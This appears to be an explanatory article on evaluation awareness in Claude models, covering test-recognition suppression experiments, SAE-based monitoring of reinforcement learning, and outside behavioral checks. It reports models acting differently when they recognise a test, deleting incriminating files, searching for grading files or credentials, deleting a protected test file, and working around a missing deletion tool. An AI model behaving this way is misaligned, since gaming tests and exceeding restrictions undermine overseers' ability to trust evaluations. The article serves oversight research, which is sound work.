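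Hua would find the result more convincing with a direction unrelated to wrongdoing. One of Anthropic's contrast vectors nearly meets this condition, because its prompts differ only in whether the assistant is being tested or is talking with a user. In one scenario, the model originally refused to delete incriminating files, and its reply didn't mention a test. Suppressing the vector led the model to delete them.

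Hua also suggested suppressing more strongly, by steering at several layers or averaging the most effective vectors. Both had worked in Hua's own experiments, so Anthropic's results may understate the effect. Another question was what share of all testing-related features had risen, which would show whether the four in the table were typical. A commenter proposed building contrast vectors from real user requests and close imitations of them. Hua replied that the open models of the time probably couldn't detect such subtle differences, and that the method might add noise.

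Hua also asked whether a model retrained without the environments that most activated these features would be less aware of tests and less aligned. Claude Opus 4.5 is a rough test of this, because Anthropic stopped using honeypot-like training prompts for it. According to Hua's account of its system card, Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but suppressing the related directions had little effect on misalignment. Hua tentatively guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognizing a test as a reminder to behave well. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the honeypot prompts.

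For Opus 4.5, Hua wanted suppression strong enough to stop the model from mentioning tests at all. A commenter objected that this might only make the model less willing to say that it recognized a test, while the recognition still influenced its behavior. Hua answered that recognition and mentions should decrease together if the vectors come from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model mentioning tests. That is plausible, but counting mentions can't show whether the model still recognizes tests.

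### Tracing behavior to features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features to monitor reinforcement learning. The researchers selected features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, and regularly sampled transcripts from training. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

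In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched for files revealing how its work would be graded. In another, a feature for guilt activated as the model emptied files instead of deleting them, because a bug had left it without a deletion tool. Rewarding that workaround could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

This monitoring examines one model at a time, so it doesn't measure a feature shift. It also produces many flags, since with 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The later sorting is therefore essential, but Anthropic gives examples of it instead of reporting how many problems the sorting misses.

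The researchers then asked whether post-training had caused the model's misbehavior. They took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misaligned action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common in the final model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common. Choosing transcripts in which a post-trained model had already misbehaved probably favored finding increases, which makes the decreases more convincing.

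Anthropic "found it difficult to pinpoint the effects to particular internal representations". A feature's effect often changed during post-training, so a behavior could change without a matching change in the feature's activation. How strongly steering with a feature affected behavior also did not clearly correlate with how far its activation had shifted. Vetter and colleagues had found the same in much smaller models. Searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples in which very similar behavior had been rewarded.

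When a feature related to misbehavior becomes more active, misbehavior may become either more or less common. In a transcript where the model searched for login credentials, subtracting the feature for unsafe and risky code made it do the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognized the danger and refused. In some other cases, moderate steering with similar features increased misbehavior and stronger steering reduced it.

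Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three contrast vectors related to testing and monitoring. The control vectors came from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, and so match the way the contrast vectors were made better than random SAE features do. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mostly as cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the unsteered rates of two earlier Claude models.

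The SAE also seems to have missed references to a grader in the model's activations. When the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, another tool, which describes activations in words, found such references on about 10% of tokens, but no corresponding SAE feature appeared. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one, although it warns that the tool's descriptions can contain invented details. Because SAEs may miss features in this way, it is only weakly reassuring that the earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5 found no deception or secrecy features among those that had changed.

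### Newer models and release decisions

Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in earlier models, so its effect hasn't declined steadily from one model to the next. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behavior so far.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that internal signs that the model recognized a test were connected to a concrete choice it made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared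 with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. He or she criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much this recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a judge's opinion that recognition shaped a choice doesn't show what the model would have done without it.

These findings matter for release decisions because they affect how much a good test score can be trusted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing the company's August risk assessment. That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Its argument relies on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted computing environments as well as on the alignment tests.

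### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's SAEs, model snapshots and training data are private. Outsiders can read the labels and example texts that Anthropic chose to publish, but they can't repeat a ranking with a second SAE, look for features that the researchers overlooked, try stronger suppression or measure a noise floor. Open models allow more of these checks, and Google's public SAEs for Gemma 3 let anyone attempt a similar comparison. OpenAI's work on the toxic persona feature is less comparable to a release audit, because the researchers had deliberately induced the misalignment.

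Outsiders can still test behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the comparison used a single environment and a line peralice chose because it seemed most likely to matter. Still, unlike the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, the comparison measures the size of the effect directly.
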